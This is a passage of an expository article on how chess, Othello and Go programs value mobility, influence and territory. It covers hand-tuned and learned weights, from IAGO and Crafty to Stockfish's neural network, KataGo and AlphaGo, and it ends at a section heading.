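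Later programmers developed this into temporal-difference learning, which uses later scores and the final result to correct earlier scores. Schaeffer and two colleagues used it in 2001 to learn weights for Chinook, which played as well with them as with weights set by hand. They got the best results when the program searched as deeply in training as it would in real games. The team behind the chess computer Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, also found that deeper searches during tuning led to better weights. The right weight for mobility therefore depends on how deeply the program searches. A deep search may reach the moves that lose a cramped piece, while a shallow search has to rely on the evaluation function to account for the danger.

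Some temporal-difference experiments provide no direct evidence about mobility. Beal and Smith, for example, had a chess program learn piece values through self-play, using an evaluation formula that counted only material. In five separate trials, the learned values beat the traditional ones. Because the formula had no other terms, those values presumably also had to include the average benefit of a piece's moves.

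Gomboc and his colleagues took a different approach and tuned Crafty to agree with human experts. They used 32,768 positions from a series of books in which annotators mark each position on a seven-step scale, from White winning to Black winning. For every pair of positions, they checked whether Crafty and the annotators put the two in the same order. Their measure of agreement, for *n* positions, was

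τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Twenty-five positions form 300 pairs. If 162 pairs are in the same order and 83 in the opposite order, with the rest tied, τ is (162 − 83)/300, or about 0.26. The tuning procedure tried slightly higher and lower values for each weight, and moved the weight in whichever direction increased τ.

One version of Crafty started with eleven weights set to 50, on a scale where a pawn is worth 100, so even knights and bishops counted as half a pawn. It scored only 2.4% in 400 games against the normal Crafty. After 300 rounds of tuning, it scored 51%.

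None of the eleven weights was for mobility itself. The closest was the bonus for a rook on an open file, which Hyatt had recommended as a better way to reward a rook's freedom. *Tuning Evaluation Functions by Maximizing Concordance* (Gomboc, 2004) added a run with equal numbers of positions from each step of the scale. The open-file bonus fell in one run, hardly changed in another and rose in the last.

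| Starting weights | Positions used | Bonus before | Bonus after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All set to 50 | Random sample | 50 | 42 |
| Crafty's own | Random sample | 24 | 26 |
| Crafty's own | Equal numbers from each step | 24 | 40 |

At the end of the first run, the program with a bonus of 42 scored 49.5% against the normal Crafty, which has a bonus of 24. Other weights also differed, but the result suggests that a program can play about equally well with quite different bonuses for this kind of mobility.

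A program can also come to agree more with experts without playing better. In the first run, τ kept rising after round 300 while the program's results got slightly worse. The Deep Thought team had seen something similar when they fitted their program to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. A weight tuned this way partly measures how much human experts value freedom of action, and they may value it somewhat more or less than is best for a program.

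Many amateur programmers now tune their weights to the results of games instead, using a method named after the chess program Texel. It turns a score *s*, in hundredths of a pawn, into an expected result between 0 and 1:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*Ks*/400))

*K* is a constant fitted to the data. The method then looks for weights that minimise the average squared difference between *E* and the actual result, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Suppose *K* is 1 and the program scores a group of positions at +100, so *E* is 0.64. If White has more moves in all of them and averaged 0.70, raising the mobility weight will reduce the error, but if White averaged 0.60, lowering it will. Like Slater's line, this method measures how strongly mobility correlates with winning. The programmer still has to play matches with the new weights to learn whether a program should pursue mobility.

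### When features overlap

A weight shows only what a feature adds to the other features in the same formula. Suppose that every rook on an open file attacks exactly five more squares than a rook on a closed one. A programmer could give 20 points for the open file and nothing for mobility, nothing for the file and 4 points for each square, or 30 points for the file and *minus* 2 for each square. The program would make the same choice between the two files in all three cases, because the open file always scores 20 points more. A negative mobility weight therefore does not by itself show that freedom is harmful, because another term may be giving too many points for the same freedom.

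The number of extra squares a rook gets from an open file varies, which helps a tuning procedure separate the value of mobility from that of the open file, but the two still overlap heavily. In Stockfish's code, a rook that moves from a closed file with four squares of mobility to an open file with nine gains 37 points for mobility and 49 for the open file in the middlegame. The mobility table therefore accounts for less than half of the combined gain.

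Slater and Hyatt drew opposite conclusions from the overlap between mobility and other evaluation features. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, Slater suggested that mobility alone might replace rooks on open files and many of Shannon's other features. Hyatt wanted the other features to replace most of the mobility term. Both could be right if the two approaches lead to similar scores.

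Evert notes in *Mobility Evaluation* that king-safety terms can also cover the king's mobility, and pawn-structure terms the mobility of pawns. A contributor to Zhang's discussion *New engine* suggests that piece-square tables, which give each piece a fixed bonus for the square it stands on, may already approximate its mobility on an empty board. A knight has eight moves from e4 but only two from the corner, so a table that favours the centre also favours mobile knights. The contributor recommends adding a mobility count, even a slow one, and playing games at a fixed depth to learn whether the new evaluation is better before spending time speeding it up.

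Moves also differ in value. In *What is the current consensus on mobility evaluation?*, a programmer who has measured the values of different pieces reports that forward moves are typically worth about twice as much as sideways or backward ones. A program that gives all moves the same weight will therefore undervalue forward moves and overvalue the others, and its best single weight will be an average of the two values.

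Overlapping weights can also drift together during tuning. In Gomboc and colleagues' second run, one weight for king safety rose from 100 to 362, while another, which controlled how differently the program treated the two kings, fell from −40 to −132. The program became very careful about its own king and almost ignored the opponent's, and its results got worse. When the researchers held both weights constant and tuned the other nine, the program played about as well as before.

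Gomboc later traced the problem to the choice of positions. The books contained about 155,000 positions marked as winning for White but only 38,000 where Black had a slight edge. The tuning procedure had improved agreement on the common kinds of position by worsening it on the rare ones. With equal numbers of each kind, the two weights stayed close to their original values. An unbalanced collection of games could likewise produce a strange weight for mobility.

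### From tables to a neural network

*Giraffe* had shown by 2015 that a network trained mainly through self-play could evaluate chess positions about as well as the thousands of lines of hand-written rules in leading programs. In September 2020, Stockfish 12 added a small efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE). Its inputs recorded where the pieces stood relative to the king. Most moves change only a few of these inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This made the network fast enough for a search that evaluates millions of positions a second.

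Stockfish's 2022 code used the network by default, but users could still switch back to the hand-written evaluation. The developers deleted that evaluation in 2023, with almost no loss of strength, and Stockfish has had no mobility tables since. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without the old evaluation.

Stockfish's early neural networks may have learned to reward mobility without any instruction to count squares. The developers trained them to predict scores from the program's own searches, which used a hand-written evaluation that included mobility tables. So the lack of an explicit instruction does not show that mobility had stopped being useful. But nobody can now look up what an extra square is worth to a rook, because any such value is spread across millions of numbers inside the network.

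## Othello: why having fewer discs and more moves wins

Two players play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, using discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken straight line between it and another of the player's own discs, then flips those enemy discs. Players must move if they can and pass otherwise. When neither can move, whoever has more discs wins. Othello players count each disc placed as one move, so a game that fills the board has 60 moves.

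A player who collects discs early in Othello usually loses, even though the final disc count decides the result. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (Rosenbloom, 1982) describes a 1981 game between Rosenbloom's program, IAGO, and another program, The Moor. After 30 moves The Moor led by 32 discs to 2, but it had few moves to choose from, and IAGO kept leaving it with bad ones. IAGO won 51 to 13.

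### How a lead in discs becomes a shortage of moves

To move, a player needs an empty square next to an enemy disc. Discs that touch empty squares, called frontier discs, therefore give the opponent moves. Suppose that Black (B) has surrounded White (W) in the centre of the board:

```
    a b c d e f g h
1   . . . . . . . .
2   . . . . . . . .
3   . . B B B B . .
4   . . B W W B . .
5   . . B W W B . .
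6   . . B B B B . .
7   . . . . . . . .
8   . . . . . . . .
```

Black leads 12 discs to 4, but all of Black's discs are on the frontier and none of White's are. White can move to any of the 20 empty squares around the group, but Black has no legal move because no white disc touches an empty square.

White cannot keep this advantage intact, because White has to move. If White plays d2 and flips the disc on d3, both discs touch empty squares. Black now has five moves (c1, c2, d1, e1 and e2), while White would have 18 if it were White's turn. Good players therefore look for moves that flip few discs, preferably discs surrounded by others, to give the opponent as few new moves as possible.

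Having few moves is dangerous when all of them are bad, and the worst moves are usually those next to an empty corner. No line continues past a corner, so an opponent can never trap a disc there between two others. A corner disc also protects discs of the same colour next to it along the edge. If Black plays b2, diagonally next to the corner a1, White can take a1 once it has a disc further along that diagonal with only black discs in between.

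Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1995), in *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies Through Evolutionary Neural Networks*, describe losing this way to one of their own programs. They played Black and held almost all of the edges but no corners. After White moved to f2, their only legal moves were b2, g2 and g7, each of which gave up a corner. White then took all four corners and won 48–16.

A corner is not always worth taking, however. IAGO deliberately gave up three corners in its win against The Moor. In the first game of the 1980 world championship match, Jonathan Cerf let Takuya Mimura take a corner because Cerf could then secure three sides of the board. Cerf won 44–20.

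Keeping one's disc count low is not enough, because the discs may be badly placed. Rosenbloom shows a position in which Black has 7 discs to White's 39 but only two legal moves, both of which give White a corner.

### IAGO's formula

The first version of IAGO gave each square a fixed value, high for corners and low for the squares next to them. In a 1980 tournament it lost 43–21 to the world champion, Hiroshi Inoue, who made six moves in a row near the end while IAGO had to pass. Rosenbloom then built a new evaluation function around three concepts:

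- **Stability** measures discs that the opponent can never flip, such as those in corners.
- **Current mobility** compares the moves the two players have now.
- **Potential mobility** estimates future moves from the opponent's frontier discs and the empty squares around them.

For current mobility, IAGO counts a square twice if only one player can move there, and once for each player if both can. If the program's total is *p* and the opponent's is *o*, the score is

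1000 × (*p* − *o*) / (*p* + *o* + 2)

with any fraction dropped. A lead of 4 to 1 scores 428, but a lead of 15 to 11 scores only 142, although it is larger by one. Like Stockfish's curved mobility tables, the formula gives most credit for restricting an opponent who already has few moves. In the position above, White's score is 952 before playing d2 and 565 afterwards.

Potential mobility combines three counts. For White in the diagram, the first two are the 12 black frontier discs and the 20 empty squares next to them. The third is the total number of empty neighbours of each black disc, which is 44 because a square counts once for every black disc it touches. All three counts are zero for Black. These counts can reveal an advantage before it produces legal moves. In the second game of the Cerf–Mimura match, Rosenbloom found that each lead in legal moves followed a peak in potential mobility.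 Mimura had an early lead in potential mobility but never turned it into a lead in legal moves, and lost.

IAGO's full evaluation at move *m* is

(312 + 6.24*m*) × edge stability + 36 × internal stability + *c* × current mobility + 99 × potential mobility

where *c* is 50 + 2*m* up to move 25 and 75 + *m* after that. Edge stability covers the corners and edges, and internal stability covers the other squares. Each of the four scores can run from −1000 to 1000, so their weights are comparable.

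| Weight | Move 10 | Move 25 | Move 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge stability | 374 | 468 | 562 |
| Internal stability | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Current mobility | 70 | 100 | 115 |
| Potential mobility | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Potential mobility counts for more than current mobility until move 25. Edge stability has by far the largest weight, but its score often stays small until one player is about to win a corner. The mobility terms can therefore determine the choice of moves through the middle of the game, and edge stability becomes the main factor once mobility has produced a permanent gain. From about move 46, IAGO could search every remaining line of play and no longer needed the formula.

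Rosenbloom started from opinions about how important each term was, then tested a limited number of variations by playing versions of IAGO against each other. The new version won all eight of its games at the 1981 tournament. He had also moved the program to a different computer and improved it in other ways, so the results do not measure the value of mobility alone.

IAGO was poor at distinguishing good moves from bad ones, much like chess programs that count unsafe squares. In a game against the program Aldaron, IAGO had 11 legal moves at move 42, but seven of them immediately gave up a corner. Its evaluation had rated the position as good until shortly before then. IAGO won 34–30 only because Aldaron made a mistake on the second-to-last move.

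### Learning the weights from games

IAGO's formula adds up its terms as though they were independent, but a player with many potential moves often has many current ones too. Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan's program BILL accounted for such overlaps, using the method from their paper *A pattern classification approach to evaluation function learning* (1988). BILL estimated the probability of winning from a new position by comparing its features with those of positions from won and lost games, taking into account how the features varied together. According to Leouski's *Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Othello* (1995), the training data came from 3,000 games played by an earlier version of BILL, and the program learned a separate evaluation function for each move from 25 to 48. BILL surpassed IAGO, though it also had a better search.

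In *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (1995), Michael Buro tested a simpler method, logistic regression, in his program Logistello. It adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability of winning. In a 200-game match, the version using logistic regression scored 61.8% against one that combined the same features by BILL's method. Two of the 13 features measured mobility.

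Buro also identified a problem with learning from experts' games. If both players know that mobility matters, neither gets far ahead in it. Mobility then varies little between positions, so a statistical method gives it too small a weight, even if losing it would be disastrous. Buro therefore used about 60,000 games played by early versions of two programs, most of which started from unbalanced positions. Records of master chess could understate the importance of mobility for the same reason.

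Logistello later dropped its mobility features and instead looked up patterns of discs in tables, as Buro (2000) explains in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*. For example, a row of eight squares has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements, because each square can be black, white or empty. The program stored a number for every arrangement it used, and evaluated a position by adding the numbers for 46 rows, columns, diagonals and corner areas, plus another that depended on whether the number of empty squares was odd or even. Buro fitted about 1.2 million of these numbers to several million positions from games the program had played against itself.

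The tables still included mobility. A row that begins with an empty square, a white disc and a black disc lets Black move to the empty square, so the number for that row can include a bonus for that move. Adding up these bonuses over many lines gives an approximate move count, though a move that flips discs in two directions counts twice.

The new version was much stronger. When both searched equally deep, the old version scored between 26% and 35% against it, depending on the depth. Buro thinks the old version had given mobility a large weight partly to make up for errors in how it combined patterns. In August 1997 Logistello won all six games of a match against the world champion, Takeshi Murakami.

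### Networks that discovered mobility

Rosenbloom and Buro knew about mobility when they designed their programs. Moriarty and Miikkulainen wanted to see whether neural networks could discover it from the results of games alone. Their networks received only the positions of the discs and gave each square a score. The program played on the legal square with the highest score, without looking ahead.

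The researchers kept a population of 50 networks. In each generation, they replaced the weakest with new networks made by combining and randomly altering the most successful. The networks first played against an opponent that moved at random. Within 100 generations, the best networks won 97% of their games. They used a positional strategy common among human beginners, taking corners and edges and avoiding the squares next to corners.

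The next opponent was a program that searched three plies ahead and used a positional evaluation similar to IAGO's. Moriarty and Miikkulainen had left out IAGO's mobility terms to create a weakness. The networks did very poorly at first, but after another 2,000 generations the best won 70% of their games. They still took corners whenever they could, but now gave edges less priority, flipped fewer discs and stayed near the centre. In the middle and late game, they had on average about twice as many available moves as their opponent.

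The networks kept this style against the random opponent. The table shows average disc counts after 40 moves.

| Network | Network's discs | Random opponent's discs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only against the random opponent | 25 | 20 |
| Trained further against the searching program | 16 | 29 |

David Shaman, the 1993 world champion, examined records of the games and agreed that the networks were playing for mobility. He compared them to someone who has recently learned the idea. Such a player, he said, usually chooses the right type of move but only occasionally the best one, and sometimes plays an inexplicably bad move.

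Moriarty and Miikkulainen think the networks found the strategy because they were losing. Their positional play was worse than the program's, so they ended up with few discs, and then learned to win from such positions by having more moves. Human players would probably have tried to improve their positional play instead. Othello players widely believe that people discovered mobility only once, in Japan, and that it then spread to other countries.

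Mobility was an especially effective strategy in this experiment because the opponent did not take it into account, so the result does not show that every learning program would find it. Networks with a fixed structure won only 7% of their games against the same opponent, and in preliminary trials even the more flexible networks could not beat BILL, which did take mobility into account.

Later experiments removed the planted weakness. In *Evolved neural networks learning Othello strategies* (2003), Chong, Ku and colleagues had networks compete against each other, with each network evaluating positions in a minimax search. Over 1,000 generations, the networks' style went from random to positional to mobility-based, the same order as before. *Observing the Evolution of Neural Networks Learning to Play the Game of Othello* (2005) again found that positional play came first and mobility later.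 These networks had a fixed structure, but it included a layer that processed the layout of the board, which the researchers believe contributed to the networks' success. Searching only two plies ahead, the networks beat programs that searched deeper.

Leouski trained his program by self-play with temporal-difference learning instead of evolution. It won up to 54 of 60 games against a program that used mobility and stability. He thought his program had gained "some concept of mobility", but he based this on watching it play, which is weaker evidence than a count of its moves.

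### Perfect play ends in a draw

Othello is one of the few popular board games that have been solved. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) gives a computer proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The proof started with 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares, chosen so that their results would settle the game. To solve these, Takizawa used the Othello program Edax to search about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares to the end of the game. This is a weak solution, which lets a program guarantee at least a draw from the starting position but does not give the result of every possible position.

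Takizawa used estimates to choose which positions to search, but the proof does not depend on mobility or any other proxy, so it provides an independent check. Takizawa published one complete game of perfect play, and replaying it gives the following counts, all taken with Black to move. White's legal moves are those White would have if it were White's turn.

| Moves played | Black's discs | White's discs | Black's legal moves | White's legal moves |
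|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 30 | 22 | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| 40 | 25 | 19 | 10 | 6 |

All three positions are draws with perfect play, so Black's lead in mobility after 40 moves was not enough to win. Black led partly because White had just moved and opened new squares to Black. After Black's next move, Black would have had nine moves and White seven. White also had the advantage of making the last move of the game, after which Black could not flip any discs back.

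The disc count was far more misleading. With five squares left, Black led by 44 discs to 15, and the game still ended 32–32.

One game cannot show how often mobility predicts the right result. Takizawa's published data on the solved positions would allow a much larger test, but the data cover the positions the proof required, which are not typical of ordinary play. Some positions that Edax evaluated as clearly won or lost took a very long time to solve. Takizawa suspects that Edax's estimates contain systematic errors, especially in positions that rarely occur in real games.

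### Why the obligation to move matters

The case for mobility is stronger in Othello than in chess because it is clear from the rules how a shortage of moves leads to defeat. Designers found mobility useful in their programs, and networks learned to play for it without having it built in. Chess players with more moves often have them because they already have more or better pieces, whereas an Othello player can have more moves while far behind in discs.

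But much of this advantage depends on the obligation to move. Running out of safe moves in Othello is a form of zugzwang, which is rare in chess until the endgame. If players could pass freely, Black could have declined to play b2, g2 or g7 in Moriarty and Miikkulainen's example. White would have had to find another way to make progress, and if White had passed too, the game would have ended with Black well ahead.

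Having no moves can even be better than having one. In the diagram above, Black has to pass, and White must open up the position. If Black's only legal move were next to a corner, Black would have to play it.

Rosenbloom gives two reasons to seek more moves than the opponent. A player with few moves can be forced onto bad squares, while a player with many has a better chance of finding a sequence that achieves a goal. The first reason depends on Othello's rules and is mostly about restricting the opponent. The second is closer to the general argument for keeping options open, and would still apply if players could pass. The Othello experiments do not separate the two, because the successful programs had more moves themselves and also left their opponents fewer. Training networks on a version of Othello with optional passes would help show how much mobility still matters when nobody has to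 make a bad move.

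## Influence against territory in Go, from early programs to self-taught ones

An Othello player who runs out of safe moves has to play a bad one, but a Go player can pass. In Go, players trade secure gains against freedom of action, with one player taking points and the other getting strong stones that face an open part of the board.

### Points in the corner, a wall outside

A common version of the trade starts with a white stone on D4, the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from each edge. Black (B) invades at C3, the 3-3 point. White (W) blocks at D3, Black extends to C4 and White extends to D5:

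```
6   . . . . . . . .
5   . . . W . . . .
4   . . B W . . . .
3   . . B W . . . .
2   . . . . . . . .
1   . . . . . . . .
    A B C D E F G H
```

Black can now make a living group and some territory in the corner. White has surrounded nothing yet but has thickness, a strong wall that faces the rest of the board. With a few more stones further away, the wall could become part of a moyo, a large, loose framework of likely territory that Black can still invade.

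The British Go Association's *Using Your Influence* describes influence as general usefulness. Stones that face the edge do some jobs very well and are unlikely to help with others, while stones that face outwards may help with any of them. In the article's main example, players consider the territory and the influence roughly equal in value, but only if the wall that provides the influence eventually does one of these jobs. The article warns against assuming too early which one it will be. On this account, much of the value of influence comes from being able to choose later how to use it.

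Masters were less willing to give up influence for territory early in the game. According to DeepMind (2017), players had long considered the textbook version of the 3-3 invasion unsuitable for the opening because it gave the opponent too much influence. A wall of stones has more possible uses when most of the board is empty.

### Spreading numbers across the board

Early programmers needed a way to calculate influence. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program to beat a human player, an absolute beginner, according to Bouzy and Cazenave's survey *Computer Go* (2001). The program relied mainly on a numerical map of influence.

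Zobrist's method gives each black stone a value of +50, each white stone −50 and each empty point 0. The program then goes through the board four times, and each time every positive point adds 1 to each neighbouring point and every negative point subtracts 1. In *Complex Preprocessing for Pattern Recognition*, Zobrist compared this "smearing" to the flow of heat. He used it to find groups of stones, as people do by eye, and the borders between them, where positive numbers meet negative ones.

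Suppose that two black stones stand on the same line with two empty points between them. After three rounds, the map looks like this, with dots for zeros and B for the stones:

```
. . . 1 . . 1 . . .
. . 2 2 2 2 2 2 . .
. 2 4 6 5 5 6 4 2 .
1 2 6 B 7 7 B 6 2 1
. 2 4 6 5 5 6 4 2 .
. . 2 2 2 2 2 2 . .
. . . 1 . . 1 . . .
```

Each of the two points in the middle touches one stone, so it gains 1 in the first round. In the second round it gains 2, because the other middle point is now positive too. By the third round all four of its neighbours are positive, so it gains 4 and reaches a total of 7.

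The map gives Black some influence over 40 empty points, far more than two stones can secure as territory. In *Mathematical morphology applied to computer go*, Bouzy argued that this kind of spreading identifies influence but not territory. He borrowed a remedy from image processing, where programs expand a shape (dilation) and then shrink it (erosion) to fill small gaps without enlarging the outline.

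In Bouzy's erosion step, each point loses 1 for every neighbour that is zero or belongs to the other player, and stops at zero. After *d* dilations, the program performs *d*(*d* − 1) + 1 erosions, just enough to remove everything that a lone stone has spread. In the example, three dilations are followed by seven erosions, which reduce 38 of the 40 empty points to zero. The two points between the stones keep their value of 7, and Bouzy's method counts only these as territory.

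Bouzy also changed the scoring of empty points next to both colours. An empty point with two black neighbours and one white one gains 1 for Black in Zobrist's method but nothing in Bouzy's.

### Testing the maps

In *Learning to Estimate Potential Territory in the Game of Go*, Van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk tested such maps on 906 games from an online server, played on a nine-by-nine board. For each position, they added up the points a map gave each player and checked whether the player with more went on to win. The table also includes a much simpler method, which gives each empty point to the player with the nearest stone.

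| Method | Correct winner, all stones counted | Correct winner, dead stones removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest stone | 60.2% | 73.8% |
| Zobrist's influence | 61.0% | 73.6% |
| Bouzy's map, 5 dilations and 21 erosions | 55.5% | 70.2% |
| Bouzy's map, with nearest stone for the remaining points | 63.4% | 73.9% |

Dead stones are stones still on the board that their owner cannot save. A separate trained program predicted which stones were dead, and removing those stones improved every method by more than 10 percentage points. Three of the four methods then did almost equally well, so knowing which stones would survive mattered much more than the choice of influence formula. The best network trained for the task reached only 75.5%.

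Bouzy's map did poorly on its own because it left 62% of empty points undecided, though it was correct on 93% of the others. Zobrist's map left only 9% undecided but was correct on 78% of the rest. Players similarly treat territory as nearly certain and influence as a weaker claim over a larger area. The test used a 9-by-9 board, which has little open space, so it may understate how much influence matters on the standard 19-by-19 board.

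### Why influence maps gave weak judgement

Programmers also disagreed about how quickly influence should fade. Bouzy and Cazenave report that the program Go Intellect halved it with each step away from a stone, while Many Faces of Go divided it by the distance. If a stone in the centre of an empty board gives each neighbouring point a value of 1, its total influence is almost 16 with halving and about 51 with division by distance. In *Influence in go* (2012), a forum discussion, a contributor who proposed the halving rule noted that programmers had not reached a consensus in the decades since Zobrist.

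A smooth formula also has trouble with details that matter a lot in Go. In another discussion, *influence concensus map*, a contributor objects that moving a stone by one line can greatly change how much a player controls but only slightly changes a map based on distance.

The free program GNU Go used its influence map to value moves and judge the safety of groups. *Influence Function*, a chapter of its manual, explains that the program estimated territory before and after each candidate move and took the difference as the move's territorial value. It also treated a group as alive without further analysis if the group belonged to a moyo of 25 points. It treated a group with a moyo of only five points as weak, even if its search had found no way to kill the group.

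GNU Go's developers had to add many corrections to its influence calculation. For example, the program placed imaginary sources of enemy influence where an invasion was likely, such as the 3-3 point under a handicap stone. A separate search looked for ways to break into large areas that the influence map counted as territory, because the developers knew that some ways in were too difficult for the influence calculation to detect. They had no single correct value for influence in terms of territory, and GNU Go's manual describes the balance as something a programmer could adjust to change the program's style.

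The resulting programs were weak even by amateur standards. Bouzy and Cazenave describe a game in which Martin Müller, a computer Go researcher, gave the program Many Faces of Go a 29-stone head start and still won. Müller knew the program's weaknesses, and a poor influence map was only one possible cause of its loss. But Bouzy and Cazenave considered evaluation the biggest obstacle in computer Go, and warned that misjudging whether one group was alive could ruin the score for the whole board.

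### From maps to winning chances

A simpler evaluation gives each player a point for every stone on the board and for every empty point that touches only that player's stones. This works only when the players have filled almost the whole board. Bouzy and Cazenave estimate that people usually finish a full-sized game after about 250 moves, but that the count becomes reliable only after about 720, which is too far ahead for any program to search every line.

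A program can play a game to the end very quickly if it chooses the moves at random. A method called Monte Carlo Go plays many random games from the current position and averages the results. If Black owns a point at the end of 700 games out of 1,000, the program estimates Black's chance of owning it at 70%. A wall of black stones makes Black more likely to own nearby points, so the estimate includes influence without a formula for it. Bouzy and Cazenave reported in 2001 that a very simple program of this kind could beat much more complex ones on the nine-by-nine board.

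Random players miss obvious replies, so averages over their games can be badly wrong. Neural networks offered a better way to estimate who is winning. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski had trained networks to evaluate Go positions by temporal-difference learning in the 1990s, and AlphaGo later combined much larger networks with search. One of its networks estimated the probability of winning from the whole position, without scoring territory and influence separately.

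KataGo also predicts the final score and the owner of every point. Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains why this helps in training. If the program loses because it misjudged one part of the board, comparing the predicted owners with the actual ones shows which part, while the result alone does not. When Wu removed the ownership and score predictions in a shorter training run, the program learned noticeably more slowly.

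KataGo's ownership predictions put territory and influence on the same scale. If Black has a moyo of 30 empty points and a 60% chance of owning each one, with White owning it otherwise, Black can expect 18 of the points and White 12. The moyo is then worth a six-point lead, the same as six points of secure territory.

The predictions do not isolate influence, though. In the forum thread *KataGo does not show influence* (2019), a contributor explains that the program estimates who will own each point at the end of the game. If a wall helps Black attack a group and gain territory on the far side of it, Black's chances of owning points may rise there rather than next to the wall. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that KataGo does not use this ownership map to choose its moves. The map helps train the network, and people can use it to study a position.

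AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in October 2017, learned only from games against itself. Its developers listed influence and territory among the concepts it had "discovered from first principles" (quoted in Rose-Hulman course slides, 2024). It learned to handle ladders, a simple capturing sequence that beginners learn early, only much later in training. The network had no output labelled "influence", so the developers were interpreting how it played.

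### AlphaGo's early invasion

AlphaGo surprised professionals by invading at the 3-3 point early in the game, when masters thought this gave the opponent too valuable a wall. But it did not play the whole textbook sequence, which in the corner above includes four more moves: Black plays D2, White blocks at E2, Black connects at C2 and White protects the wall at F3. These moves make Black's corner safer but also extend White's wall along the bottom of the board.

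AlphaGo left those moves out. DeepMind describes Black's corner as slightly less secure, but Black has taken territory and conceded only moderate influence. Black can make the group safe either by escaping along the left side or by playing the missing moves later, so if White prevents one, Black can choose the other. By April 2017, at least one professional had tried the idea in an official game, and it has since become a routine opening move.

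AlphaGo Zero sometimes left its own corners unfinished. 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* found that in about five of its 20 published games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, AlphaGo Zero ignored a move approaching its corner stone. This let its opponent invade at the 3-3 point, and AlphaGo Zero then sacrificed a stone to capture the invader. The games were all against the same opponent, so they do not show how often the pattern would work against others.

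Such moves seem to follow the advice to keep options open, but they also free the player's next turn. A player may leave a corner unfinished simply because a move elsewhere is worth more.

Other moves by AlphaGo went against the advice to wait. Early in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, it threatened to cut two of Lee's stones apart, and Lee connected them. Many teachers would call this exchange *aji keshi*, because it removed a weakness that AlphaGo might have used later. A program that can predict the reply and judge the resulting position may have less to gain from waiting than a human player does.

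### Changes in professional play

Professionals soon began to study with Go programs, and game records help show the effect. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) used 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. According to an AI program's evaluations, the players' errors lowered their winning probability by 3.5% on average.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, covered a much longer period. They used KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move as 100 minus the percentage points of winning probability it lost compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the player's move 49%, the score was 97.

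The average quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also left known sequences earlier. The researchers defined a game's novel move as the first move that made it different from all earlier games in the collection.

| Type of move | Rise in quality after strong AI, in percentage points |
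|---|---|
| Novel moves | 1.11 |
| Other moves | 0.60 |

Before strong AI, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09 points.

Shin and colleagues found evidence that memorising the programs' openings does not fully explain this improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves rose too. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games had already left all known sequences by move 21.

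KataGo's evaluations are imperfect, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* showed that specially trained opponents could defeat it. Players who adopt its preferences will also score better when it evaluates their moves, even where those preferences are wrong. But KataGo is much stronger than any professional, so most of the measured improvement is probably real.

The study does not show whether players improved by valuing influence less. Shin and colleagues did not classify moves as territorial or influential, and they left the study of changes in style to future research.

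### Did masters overvalue influence?

One explanation for AlphaGo's early invasions is that masters had overvalued outside walls. Professionals probably would not have adopted the invasion if they still thought it gave away too much. Strong programs can also be good at reducing the value of influence. AlphaGo did this in the game where it crawled along the second line, which gave White a wall.

But AlphaGo's version of the invasion gives White less influence than the textbook version, so its success is compatible with the masters' view that the textbook wall was worth too much in the opening. The masters may have judged the wall's value about right but failed to see that Black could take the corner without completing it.

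The other explanation is that programs play for flexibility as much as masters did, but find it in different places. White can decide later how to use a wall, and Black can decide later how to make an unfinished corner safe. But the early threat against Lee is evidence against a general preference for flexibility, and programs may leave corners unfinished only because it is worth more to play elsewhere sooner. The evidence so far better supports the narrower conclusion that masters misjudged particular sequences than it supports either explanation in full.

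KataGo could help test these explanations. A researcher could have it estimate the score of many opening positions with and without the four missing moves in the corner. Black and White alternate in those moves, so it is Black's turn in either case. If masters overvalued influence, the invasion should do well even with the complete wall. If it does well only without the four moves, the masters' objection to the textbook sequence was sound.

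Leaving out the moves also avoids strengthening White, so a second test would be needed to measure flexibility. The researcher could follow KataGo's games against itself to see how Black eventually makes the corner safe. If Black escapes along the side in some games and plays the missing moves in others, and loses points when forced to choose early, keeping both options has value. If Black nearly always makes the same choice, the second option adds little. Repeating the test with deeper searches would show whether choosing early then loses fewer points.

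## What self-taught chess networks learned about mobility and safety

Much of the evidence that mobility helps chess programs comes from people who already believed it did. Shannon put a mobility term into his formula for evaluating positions, later programmers tuned its weight, and Stockfish's first neural networks learned from scores that still included hand-written mobility tables. A network that learns only by self-play provides more independent evidence. It starts with random settings and adjusts them to predict its own search's choices and the results of its games, so if it comes to prefer positions with more mobility, it did not get that preference from a programmer.

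The evolved Othello networks were evidence of this kind, but they were small, and some of them learned against an opponent with a deliberate weakness. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any person, but its knowledge is hard to interpret because it is spread over millions of unlabelled numbers.

### Reading AlphaZero's network

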